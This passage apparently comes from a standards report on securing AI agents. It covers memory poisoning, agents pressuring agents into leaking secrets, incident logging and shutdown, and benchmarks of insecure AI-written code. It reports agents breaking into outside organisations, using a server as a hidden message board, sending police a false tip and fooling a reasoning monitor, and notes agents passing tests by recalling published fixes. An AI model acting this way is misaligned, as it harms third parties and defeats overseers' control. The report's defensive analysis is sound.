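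Data tracing would be especially useful after an attack. If every note kept a link to its source emails, the firm could find and delete everything that came from the hostile one. But tracing gets harder as the agent summarises its own summaries. A summary of forty emails would inherit the restrictions on all of them, and after a few months nearly every note would have an untrusted email among its sources. If the operator banned the agent from acting on such notes, the agent could use almost none of its memory.

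The firm can reduce the problem by saving most notes in fixed fields, such as the customer's language and software version, which leave no room for instructions. It should keep refund policies in a separate store that the agent can read but not change. Mostafavi also proposes cryptographic signatures for memory entries, which would reveal tampering by someone who broke into the store. They wouldn't help against the hostile email, because the agent itself would save the false note and the signature would be genuine.

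### Messages between agents

Agents can also receive planted instructions from each other. AE Studio tested this at a hackathon, and Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes the results. Each trial gave a coding agent a faulty pricing service to repair and a secret token it was told not to share. The agent could ask for help on a forum with 24 other agents, which demanded that it first share the token and run an installation script.

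Across 181 trials on nine models, the agents posted the token 15 percent of the time and ran the script 24 percent of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2 percent and zero. The experiment used only one scenario, and DeepSeek models and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked secrets, so 15 percent isn't a rate for agents in general. But the lower rates on the ordinary forum suggest that pressure from other agents raised both figures. Keeping the token in a separate vault that the agents couldn't access would have prevented the leaks.

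TC260's draft guide on agent interaction concerns cloud providers, online marketplaces and AI developers, among others, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Network Security Standard Practice* (2026). The authentication it recommends would let an agent refuse to deal with strangers on a forum, but it wouldn't protect a support agent from a billing contractor's agent that has a valid identity and has just read an email containing malicious instructions.

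The receiving agent should therefore give a message no more authority than it would give the text the message was based on. Two companies that exchange the same few messages every day can also agree on a fixed format. The contractor's agent might send only a dispute number and one of the words "approved", "rejected" or "pending", and the firm's software would discard anything else. A fixed format wouldn't work for agents that have to discuss an unfamiliar fault, but the firm could limit those conversations to agents that can't move money or release code.

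### From OWASP's risks to requirements

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists ten risks: agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Drafters can use the list to check a standard for gaps, but they would still need to specify who must do what about a risk such as memory and context poisoning, and how a tester would check that it was done.

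The risks also overlap. A counterfeit skill that directs an agent to email the customer list is a supply chain problem, a goal hijack and a misuse of the email tool. If the standard had one section per risk, three sections might cover the same skill, or each section's author might leave it to the others. It is better to write requirements for parts of the product that a laboratory can find and test, and then note which risks each one reduces:

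| OWASP risk | A possible requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool stays off after its description changes until the operator approves the new text | Change one word, then try to call the tool |
| Unexpected code execution | Programs that the agent runs can't reach the payment service | Run a program that tries to |
| Memory and context poisoning | The agent can't change the store that holds refund policies | Try to write a new policy with the agent's credential |
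| Insecure communication between agents | The software discards messages outside the agreed format | Add an instruction to a valid message |

OWASP also has an Agent Control Standard. Before using a control from it, a drafter should check that the control names a responsible party and that a tester could observe it failing.

Each requirement in the table is much narrower than the risk beside it. An agent could meet the memory requirement and still save a false note about a customer's software version, then send her the wrong repair instructions. The standard should state which part of each risk the requirement doesn't cover, so that a buyer who sees "memory poisoning" on a certificate doesn't assume the product is immune to it.

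## Requirements for records, shutdown and incident reports

Permissions and input checks will sometimes fail, and the operator then has to stop the agent, work out what it did and tell the people affected. Several AI developers had to do this in 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Their accounts show that investigations depend heavily on the operator's records.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

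When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Warning signs had been appearing for two months. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk by OpenAI. On 8 May an agent found that it could write files to Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages, and other agents began using the server as a message board. On 26 May agents reached the internet through it. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that an internal team noticed. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents' traffic overloaded the server on 4 July and caused an outage, but that the people leading the response did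 not know about the message board. With a shared record of the behaviour seen in May, they might have recognised what they were dealing with.

OpenAI learned of its part in the attack by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because someone had used them to break in.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

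That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, a break-in from January. The evidence had existed for about seven months before anyone looked at it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched, and found no other case as severe.

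Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder cases. Claude models had used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data restricted by a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on a tool. In one case, on 18 July, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police had flagged the tip as spam, but called the delay unacceptable.

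Manifold Security, which sells AI security, counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. An operator that deleted its logs after 30 days would often have no record of the first harmful action by the time the incident was disclosed.

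### What an investigator needs

Suppose a customer of the accounting firm discovers in October that anyone can log in to its software with an empty password. The firm traces the fault to an edit that its support agent made in July. To find out how that happened, an investigator would need these records:

| Record | In this case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The engineer who gave the agent its permission, the copy of the agent, the task number | On whose authority the edit went ahead |
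| Inputs | The customer's email, the files opened, notes from memory, tool descriptions | Whether planted text came before the edit |
| Tool calls | Each edit, test and release, with its full contents and result | What changed, and which versions contain it |
| Refusals | Three blocked attempts to delete a login test | Whether the agent was already pushing against its limits |
| Approvals | Who approved the release, when, and what the screen showed | Whether the approver could have seen the dangerous line |
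| Configuration | The exact model version, settings, instructions and list of tools | Which other tasks may have the same fault |

A log of users' requests would leave out most of what happened. The security company BeyondTrust found that, over four weeks, coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in response to some 132,000 user requests, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*.

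Log entries also need enough detail to identify the account that receives data, as well as the address. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes how testers from the security company Mandiant tricked a company's AI assistant into copying private code to a GitHub account the testers controlled. GitHub was on the company's list of approved addresses, so a log showing only addresses would have looked normal.

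The log should hold the agent's original inputs and outputs, because rerunning the agent may not reproduce an incident. Participants in a NIST workshop in May pointed out that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If an agent makes a certain bad edit once in a hundred runs, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 reruns will never reproduce it. A rerun may also test the wrong system if the exact model version is unknown, and only 12 percent of the disclosures that Manifold examined gave the version.

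Many models also write out reasoning before they act. This reasoning is worth keeping, but investigators shouldn't assume it explains why a model acted. In July Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, an explanation that matched their written reasoning. In September the company withdrew this claim as too strong. It had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points midway through its transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model had usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The reruns required a full transcript, including all tool outputs.

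### Protecting the log

The gateway should write the log, and the agent should have no credentials for the log storage, so that the agent can't remove the evidence of a mistake. The gateway should also refuse any action it can't record.

The software can make tampering visible by adding to each log entry a hash of the previous entry. A hash is a short value calculated from the text, and it changes if even one letter changes. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate every later hash, so the software should send the latest one to a separate system every minute or so.

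People can also destroy evidence. On 4 July OpenAI's staff deleted the agents' messages from Artifactory while repairing it. OpenAI later described the messages, so it evidently kept some record, but a standard should require staff to copy evidence before any such clean-up.

The log is also untrusted input for whoever reads it. If the firm has a model check the log for trouble, a planted email stored there could mislead that model too. The agent's own reasoning can also mislead it. Anthropic found that a monitor reading models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it accepted the claim in the reasoning that the targets were simulated. Some alarms should therefore depend only on actions, such as a connection to an unlisted address.

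### Privacy and storage

Storage is a small problem for the accounting firm. If its agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day and each adds 20 kilobytes of text, the log grows by about 15 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the log collects customers' names, complaints and payments in one place, which makes them easier to steal.

Some buyers want their AI supplier to keep none of their data. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a product that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. If the monitoring raises an alarm, an investigator may have no text to examine, so a buyer that chooses such a product should keep its own log.

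A reasonable compromise is for the firm to keep two records. One holds times, tool names, amounts, refusals and version numbers. It contains little personal information, so the firm can keep it for years. The other holds the full text, encrypted, for perhaps a year if the agent can release code or move large sums, and for less if it only drafts replies. If each customer's text has its own encryption key, the firm can delete that text by destroying the key. The chain of fingerprints stays valid after the deletion as long as the fingerprints were computed from the encrypted text. Once the firm suspects an incident, it should stop deleting the records involved.

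### Stopping an agent completely

A standard that requires that an agent "can be stopped" should also set a time limit, measured from the decision to stop until the last outgoing request. Mandiant describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. No attacker was involved, but the agent ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions. At more than $800 a minute, ten minutes spent looking for the right manager would have cost over $8,000. The standard should also require an automatic stop at a fixed number of calls or amount of money, in case nobody is watching.

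Switching off the machine is often not enough to stop an agent, which may have started helper agents elsewhere or scheduled a job to run later. The NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that uses several connected services. The software should keep a list of everything an agent starts, and a stop command should apply to everything on that list.

Someone also has to cancel the agent's credentials, including any it came across during the task. Lebanon24 reports that OpenCode, a coding tool, told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside AI providers had leaked. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, and the account holder who has to request this may not know about the leak. An operator should know in advance who can cancel each key and how to reach them.

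Stopping an agent can cause damage by interrupting work halfway. If the support agent is stopped while releasing a software update, 400 of the firm's 1,000 customers might have the new version and the rest the old one. The operator should decide beforehand whether to finish, reverse or hold each kind of action, and the software should list every unfinished action when it stops. Each payment also needs a unique number so that the payment service can ignore a repeat after the restart.

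Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that operators who cannot see how far an incident extends may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends that operators work out before an incident what they can isolate without breaking live services. The accounting firm could, for example, block refunds and releases while the agent keeps drafting replies for a clerk to check.

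An agent also needs a way to abandon a task. Anthropic's January incident began after an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not abort its task. A standard can require a tool that lets the agent end the task and hand it to a person.

The operator can test all of this with a drill. It runs several copies of the agent, with helper agents, a scheduled job and a test payment in progress, and asks the employee on duty to stop them. The system passes if the last request leaves within the time limit, every credential on the list fails when a tester tries it, the scheduled job does not run, and the unfinished payment appears on the list. The operator should repeat the drill whenever it adds a tool that can start other programs.

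### The October practices

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for agent incidents. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although operators can use them too. National Law Review sets them out in five phases:

| Phase | Practices | Main content |
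|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Technical limits on the agent; staff, drills and risk assessments |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Monitoring at every layer; testing and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserving evidence; shutting down the agent and pausing similar ones |
| Recover | 7 | Checking containment before a restart |
| Report | 8, 9 and 10 | Telling affected parties, the government and the public |

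The evidence to preserve includes rejected tool calls, and the logs should let an investigator reconstruct the agent's steps. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want organisations to have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Before a restart, the operator might replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. For the support agent, it would be best to replay the recorded tool calls against the gateway, since the model might behave differently if it were run again.

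The agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the support agent refunds a hundred customers to clear its backlog, that is probably a control incident, and if the gateway blocks the refunds, it may be a near-miss. Refunds caused by a planted email are neither, because an attacker directed them.

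BeyondTrust's expert objects that investigators seldom know an agent's intent at first, though they do know which credential it used, what permissions it had and what it did. The Hugging Face case supports the objection. Willison records that on 16 July the company disclosed an attack by an agent without knowing which model was behind it, and that OpenAI identified itself only on 21 July.

The first steps in responding to an incident are the same whether the agent was attacked or malfunctioned. The cause matters later, because a planted email and a badly trained model need different repairs. The operator may not know the cause at first, so a standard can base the duty to respond on what the agent did and let the operator record the cause as "unknown" until it has evidence. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a revision of its general incident guidance, with one part on cybersecurity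 incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction.

Practice 8 partly addresses Parnes's complaint about outside victims. Under it, organisations should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But the false homicide tip compromised no police system, so someone reading the practice narrowly could conclude that nobody had to tell the police. A standard should require organisations to notify anyone the agent's action affected.

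### When the reporting clock starts

The practices set no deadlines for incident reports and refer organisations to the law. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, large AI developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must submit several reports.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
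|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe in one |
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | The manufacturer becomes aware of it |
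| The same Act, final report | The same | 14 days for a vulnerability; one month for an incident | A fix becomes available; the manufacturer sends the fuller notice |

The New York entry follows the wording that the legislature passed in 2025. When the governor signed the law, her office said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. That would be a weaker rule, since a developer can delay deciding by continuing to investigate.

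California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so many of the break-ins of 2026 may fall outside it. Only the EU law would affect the accounting firm, which doesn't develop models. If the firm learned at 9 a.m. on Thursday that attackers were using the weakened login check, it would have to send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Friday and the fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Sunday. Probably none of these laws would require a report on the twenty stolen refunds.

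Near-misses generally fall outside these duties too. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates formal reports to an authority from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge, which suits near-misses better. Eurasia Review proposes that each record cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and the effects. If OpenAI's staff had filed such a record in May, the team handling the July outage could have searched for it.

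A spokesman for the US Federal Trade Commission said in October that AI companies must disclose incidents "immediately", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). But each of these legal deadlines starts only when the company learns of the incident, so even a one-hour limit would have left the false homicide tip unreported for 72 days. A standard should therefore also limit how long an operator may leave logs unchecked. Anthropic now uses an automatic check that blocks certain attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. For an agent that can pay refunds or release code, a daily automated review of everything it sent outside the firm would be a modest minimum.

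## How often AI-written code is insecure, and how this is measured

Published estimates of how often AI-written code contains a security flaw range from about 3 percent to nearly 90 percent. The low figures come from scans of ordinary changes to public projects, and the high ones come from tasks that researchers chose because programmers had already got them wrong. Standards drafters who base a requirement on one of these figures need to know what it measures.

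### The catalogue of weaknesses

Most studies sort flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of software weakness types. Each type has a number. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which text from a user changes the meaning of a database command.

Suppose the accounting software lets customers look up an invoice by typing its number. A programmer or a model might write the query like this in Python:

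```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '" + number + "'")
```

The program pastes whatever the customer types into the command. If she types `' OR '1'='1`, the command asks for every invoice whose number is blank or for which 1 equals 1. That is true of all of them, so she sees everyone's invoices. The corrected version sends the command and her text separately:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?", (number,))
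```

The database now looks for an invoice numbered `' OR '1'='1` and finds none. Both versions work for a customer who types a real invoice number, so a test of ordinary use wouldn't reveal the flaw.

The corrected version may still have a different weakness that lets a customer see someone else's invoice by typing its number. To prevent that, the software needs a rule about who may see which invoice, and the query doesn't show whether one exists.

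### Early studies

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) tested GitHub Copilot, one of the first popular code generation services, by having it write programs for 89 scenarios designed around the weaknesses MITRE considers most dangerous. About 40 percent of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026).

Other researchers studied the programmers who use AI assistants. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Another early user study, by Sandoval and colleagues, reached partly conflicting conclusions, according to Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026). *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) found that professional developers who used AI assistants thought about security mainly when reviewing code, not while writing it. Their experience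 didn't reliably predict how well they handled security, so a standard can't assume that a senior reviewer will catch the flaws.

### Tests that attack the code

A program that does nothing is secure, so a useful test also has to check that the code works. *BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) had models write server applications for 392 tasks, tested whether the applications worked, and then attacked them. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct code for 62 percent of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs.

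Coding agents usually change existing software instead of writing it from scratch. To test agents on this kind of work, Zhao, Wang and colleagues collected security repairs from open-source Python projects for *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025). For each repair, they took the project's code from before the repair, removed the flawed feature and had an agent write it again from a description that didn't mention security. They kept a task only if the original flawed code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both.

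The best agent, which ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57 percent of the 186 tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8 percent. Hints about the likely weakness made the agents' code more secure but cut the share that worked by 7 percentage points. On *SecureVibeBench* (2026), a similar set of 105 tasks in C and C++, the best agent wrote correct and secure code for 23.8 percent.

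*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer agents on 450 tasks in seven programming languages. The agents' code worked in 73.6 to 91.3 percent of tasks, depending on the agent. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the benchmark's attacks in 25.1 percent of tasks. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose model was one of the six tested and ranked in the middle.

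One task was to import YAML files. The agent using Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines of code, tested them itself and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it used the default YAML reader, which creates any program object that a file names, including ones an attacker can exploit. The agents using Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe reader and passed every test.

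Agents did best on weaknesses that careful coding prevents. When the danger was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a buffer, 34.3 percent of attempts worked and were secure. The figure was 18.3 percent for access control, which means checking who may do or see what. The second flaw in the invoice lookup is a missing check of this kind. The figure was 0.7 percent when the danger was a program revealing information it should withhold. A model can learn to write every query safely, but it has to be given, or infer, the rule for who may see an invoice.

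The researchers repeated the test on four of the models with one extra sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, and its code worked about as often as before. Two other models gained 16 to 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only 1. Testing without the extra sentence shows what a beginner would get, and testing with it shows what a service could achieve by adding it to every request.

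### Whether security is catching up with correctness

Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, runs an extended version of Zhao and colleagues' test on new agents. The table shows its results from February to September 2026 for models run in the same agent software, Claude Code. The first two rows come from *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), and the rest from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

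| Model | Code works | Code works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

On this test, security improved faster than correctness but started much lower. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in different agent software, did about as well as Fable 5.1, with 42 percent of its working code secure. Endor Labs tells the agents to follow security best practices, so its figures should be higher than those from tests that never mention security. It also planned to switch to a strengthened set of tasks after June, so the later rows may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

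Agents can also score well by remembering a published repair. Compagna found agents reproducing comments from the original repairs word for word, some hundreds of characters long. After Endor Labs excluded cases like these and corrected some scoring errors, Claude Opus 4.8's secure-code score in Claude Code fell from 23.5 to 14.5 percent. Memory can also lower a score. Wu and colleagues found agents reproducing the old, vulnerable version of a project.

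The software around the model also affects the results. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 29 percent in the coding tool Cursor and 19.6 percent in Claude Code.

Veracode, another security vendor, found that models have barely improved at writing secure code. In 2025 it gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks that each had a secure and an insecure solution. The models chose the insecure one 45 percent of the time, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56 percent, up from 55 percent in the first report, even though nearly all the code was free of syntax errors. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a pass rate of 68 percent.

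The results differ partly because Veracode averages over models of all sizes, while Endor Labs tests mostly leading ones. Six of the eleven models Veracode added in 2026 scored between 50 and 53 percent.

Veracode's average also depends on which weaknesses it tests, because pass rates vary widely between them. Models passed 83 percent of the tasks on SQL injection and 87 percent of those on cryptography. They passed only 15 percent on cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant code in a web page that others view, and 12 percent on log injection, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

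The best agents have therefore probably become better at writing secure code during 2026, but a user who accepts any code that passes the functional tests would still often accept a security flaw.

### Packages that don't exist

Many of a program's components are packages downloaded from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes suggest a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register that name with only an email address and upload malicious code for the next developer who follows the model's suggestion. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

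Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that, on average, 5.2 percent of the package references from commercial models and 21.7 percent of those from open models were invented. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and found rates of 3.6 to 5.0 percent. The only open model among them, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8 percent. But the best of the newer models did no better than the best of the earlier ones, and smaller open models may still be much worse.

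Churilov's first published rates were about a quarter higher than the corrected ones. Churilov had counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the program, and had used old lists of packages. In November, Churilov corrected both errors and checked the names against the live registries.

The five models had 104 invented package names in common, so an attacker could reach users of several models by registering one of them. Few people seem to have tried this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered as real packages within about six months, at least one of which contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware.

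Checking that a package exists doesn't show that it is safe. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names invented by small models running on users' own computers already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes.

The models rank differently depending on whether false packages are counted per package reference or per answer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per reference, at 5.0 percent, but the lowest per answer, at 2.2 percent. It refused almost a third of the prompts, which lowered its per-answer rate because refusals contain no false packages.

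### Why the figures disagree

Much of the variation in estimates of how often AI-written code is insecure comes from the choice of tasks. The first Copilot study used scenarios prone to dangerous mistakes. Zhao and colleagues used only tasks that human programmers had originally got wrong, and Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest public vulnerabilities in each language. These results don't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable. If 5 percent of the accounting firm's coding tasks were this risky and its agent left a vulnerability in 75 percent of them, vulnerabilities from these risky tasks would affect just under 4 percent of all its coding tasks.

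Studies of ordinary code usually rely on static analysis, in which a scanner examines source code without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that most such tools raise many false alarms. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared two scanners with human judgements of 1,080 AI-written samples. People judged 61 percent of the samples secure, and the scanner Semgrep rated 60 percent secure. But Semgrep classified only about 65 percent of individual samples correctly. If that figure covers all the samples, Semgrep raised a false alarm on about 18 in every 100 and missed a flaw in about 17, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the total. The other scanner, CodeQL, rated 80 percent of the samples secure and classified about 61 percent correctly, so by the same arithmetic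 it missed about three quarters of the flawed samples.

Scanners can also skip broken code. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), CodeQL could analyse only the files that compiled. Language models used as judges can report flaws that don't exist. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), they had a false positive rate of nearly 50 percent, and one reported a logging flaw in code that kept no log.

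Tests that run the code are better evidence, but they can be wrong too. A test that came with a project's own repair may reject a different repair that is just as safe. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that an independent judge disputed 32.4 percent of results from one coding benchmark's inherited tests and 1.4 percent from another's handwritten tests. Those benchmarks didn't measure security, but security tests can have similar faults. Wu and colleagues' experts rewrote their inherited tests because an agent could pass some of them by adding a comment to the code.

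The comparison with human programmers depends on the unit as well. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) from open-source projects and had three older models write each one from its description. They then scanned all the versions with Semgrep. The table gives approximate rates, calculated from their totals and average lengths:

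| Semgrep findings | Human code | AI code, average of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Python, per 100 functions | 9 | 13 |
| Python, per 1,000 lines | 7 | 20 |
| C, per 100 functions | 21 | 16 |
| C, per 1,000 lines | 8 | 14 |

The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, partly because they left out error handling and other checks. As a result, AI code in C looks safer than human code per function but less safe per line. Because of the missing checks, neither measure is fair by itself. Human C code also had more high-severity findings than any model's code.

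Scans of public projects have found very different rates of weaknesses in AI-written code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* reports that one scan found weaknesses in 29.5 percent of Copilot's Python snippets. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that another found them in 12.1 percent of AI-written files. Neither figure shows whether people would have written more secure code.

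Kraishan compared pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, made by coding agents and by people from December 2024 to July 2025. A scan found a suspicious pattern in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of the people's, but the rates per line were similar. People may have given the agents easier jobs. The scan also looked for only eight kinds of weakness and could not have detected, for example, a missing rule about who may see an invoice.

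Counts of published vulnerabilities avoid false alarms, but they miss most cases. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traced 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code between May 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose from 6 in January to 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech lab estimates that the true number is 5 to 10 times higher, because many projects remove the traces that AI tools leave. The monthly number could have risen because people are using more AI-written code, even if the code is no worse.

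### Measures a standard could rely on

Tests that run the code and attack it are the best basis for a requirement. A maker could report how often its service writes code that works, and how often that code is also secure, with and without a security reminder. It should also name the model and the agent software, since changing either can alter the result. The tester should use tasks the maker hasn't seen, and confirm that each security test fails a program with a known flaw and passes a corrected version.

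Skilled programmers should attempt some of the same tasks as the agent under the same conditions, a comparison the main attack-based benchmarks don't include. If the programmers make as many mistakes as the agent, that would support equally strict rules for human-written and AI-written code.

Scanner results are too unreliable to certify a service, though a sudden rise in findings after an update is a good reason to investigate. Invented packages are easier to measure, because a tester can check every name against the registry on the day the service suggests it. A standard should limit the rate of invented packages per package reference as well as per answer, so that a service can't pass by refusing difficult requests.

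A single limit, such as "no more than 10 percent of generated code may be vulnerable", would be easy to meet by choosing easy tasks. Separate limits for each weakness would be harder to game. The limit for SQL injection could be close to zero, since the fix is well known and models already apply it most of the time. For flaws that let people see data they shouldn't, the tester would first have to tell the service who may see which data, then check whether its code enforces that rule.

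## Requirements for code generation services and the code they produce

A service that meets a limit for each weakness will still write some flawed code. Even the best models in Veracode's October 2026 test failed more than a quarter of its security tasks, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. A standard can therefore regulate the service that writes the code, the code itself, or the process by which a firm accepts code into its product. Each approach might have stopped the support agent's edit that let anyone log in to the accounting software with an empty password:

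| What the standard regulates | How it might have stopped the edit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Service | The agent warns the engineer that the edit weakens a login check | Code from other services, and rules that nobody told the service |
| Code | A test tries an empty password and blocks the release | Flaws that nobody wrote a test for |
| Process | The engineer responsible for logins has to approve the edit | Flaws that a hurried reviewer overlooks |

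Amazon's cloud business, AWS, similarly divides its advice on coding agents into controls that shape code as the agent writes it and controls that check it before release. It recommends adding both to a firm's existing security controls.

### What the service should do by default

Glas, Nirschl and colleagues point out in *Insecure by design?* that one reason models' output isn't secure by default is that they learn from open-source code of varying quality. Testing the generated code is easier and more informative than requiring developers to remove flawed code from the training data. A laboratory could check only a tiny sample of that data, and the company selling the coding agent often rents its model from someone else. A standard could still reasonably impose a lighter duty on training data, such as recording its sources and excluding known malware.

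Secure defaults are more practical. OpenSSF's *Secure AI/ML-Driven Software Development (LFEL1012)*, a course for programmers, advises them to tell the assistant explicitly to write secure code. Many will forget, so the service should add the instruction itself. One ready-made set of security rules for coding assistants is CodeGuard, which Cisco donated to the Coalition for Secure AI in February 2026, according to OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026). The rules cover areas such as cryptography, input validation and access control, and they work with several competing assistants. Because the benefit of such instructions varies a lot between models, a laboratory should test a newly installed service with its default settings, not one that the maker has tuned for the test.

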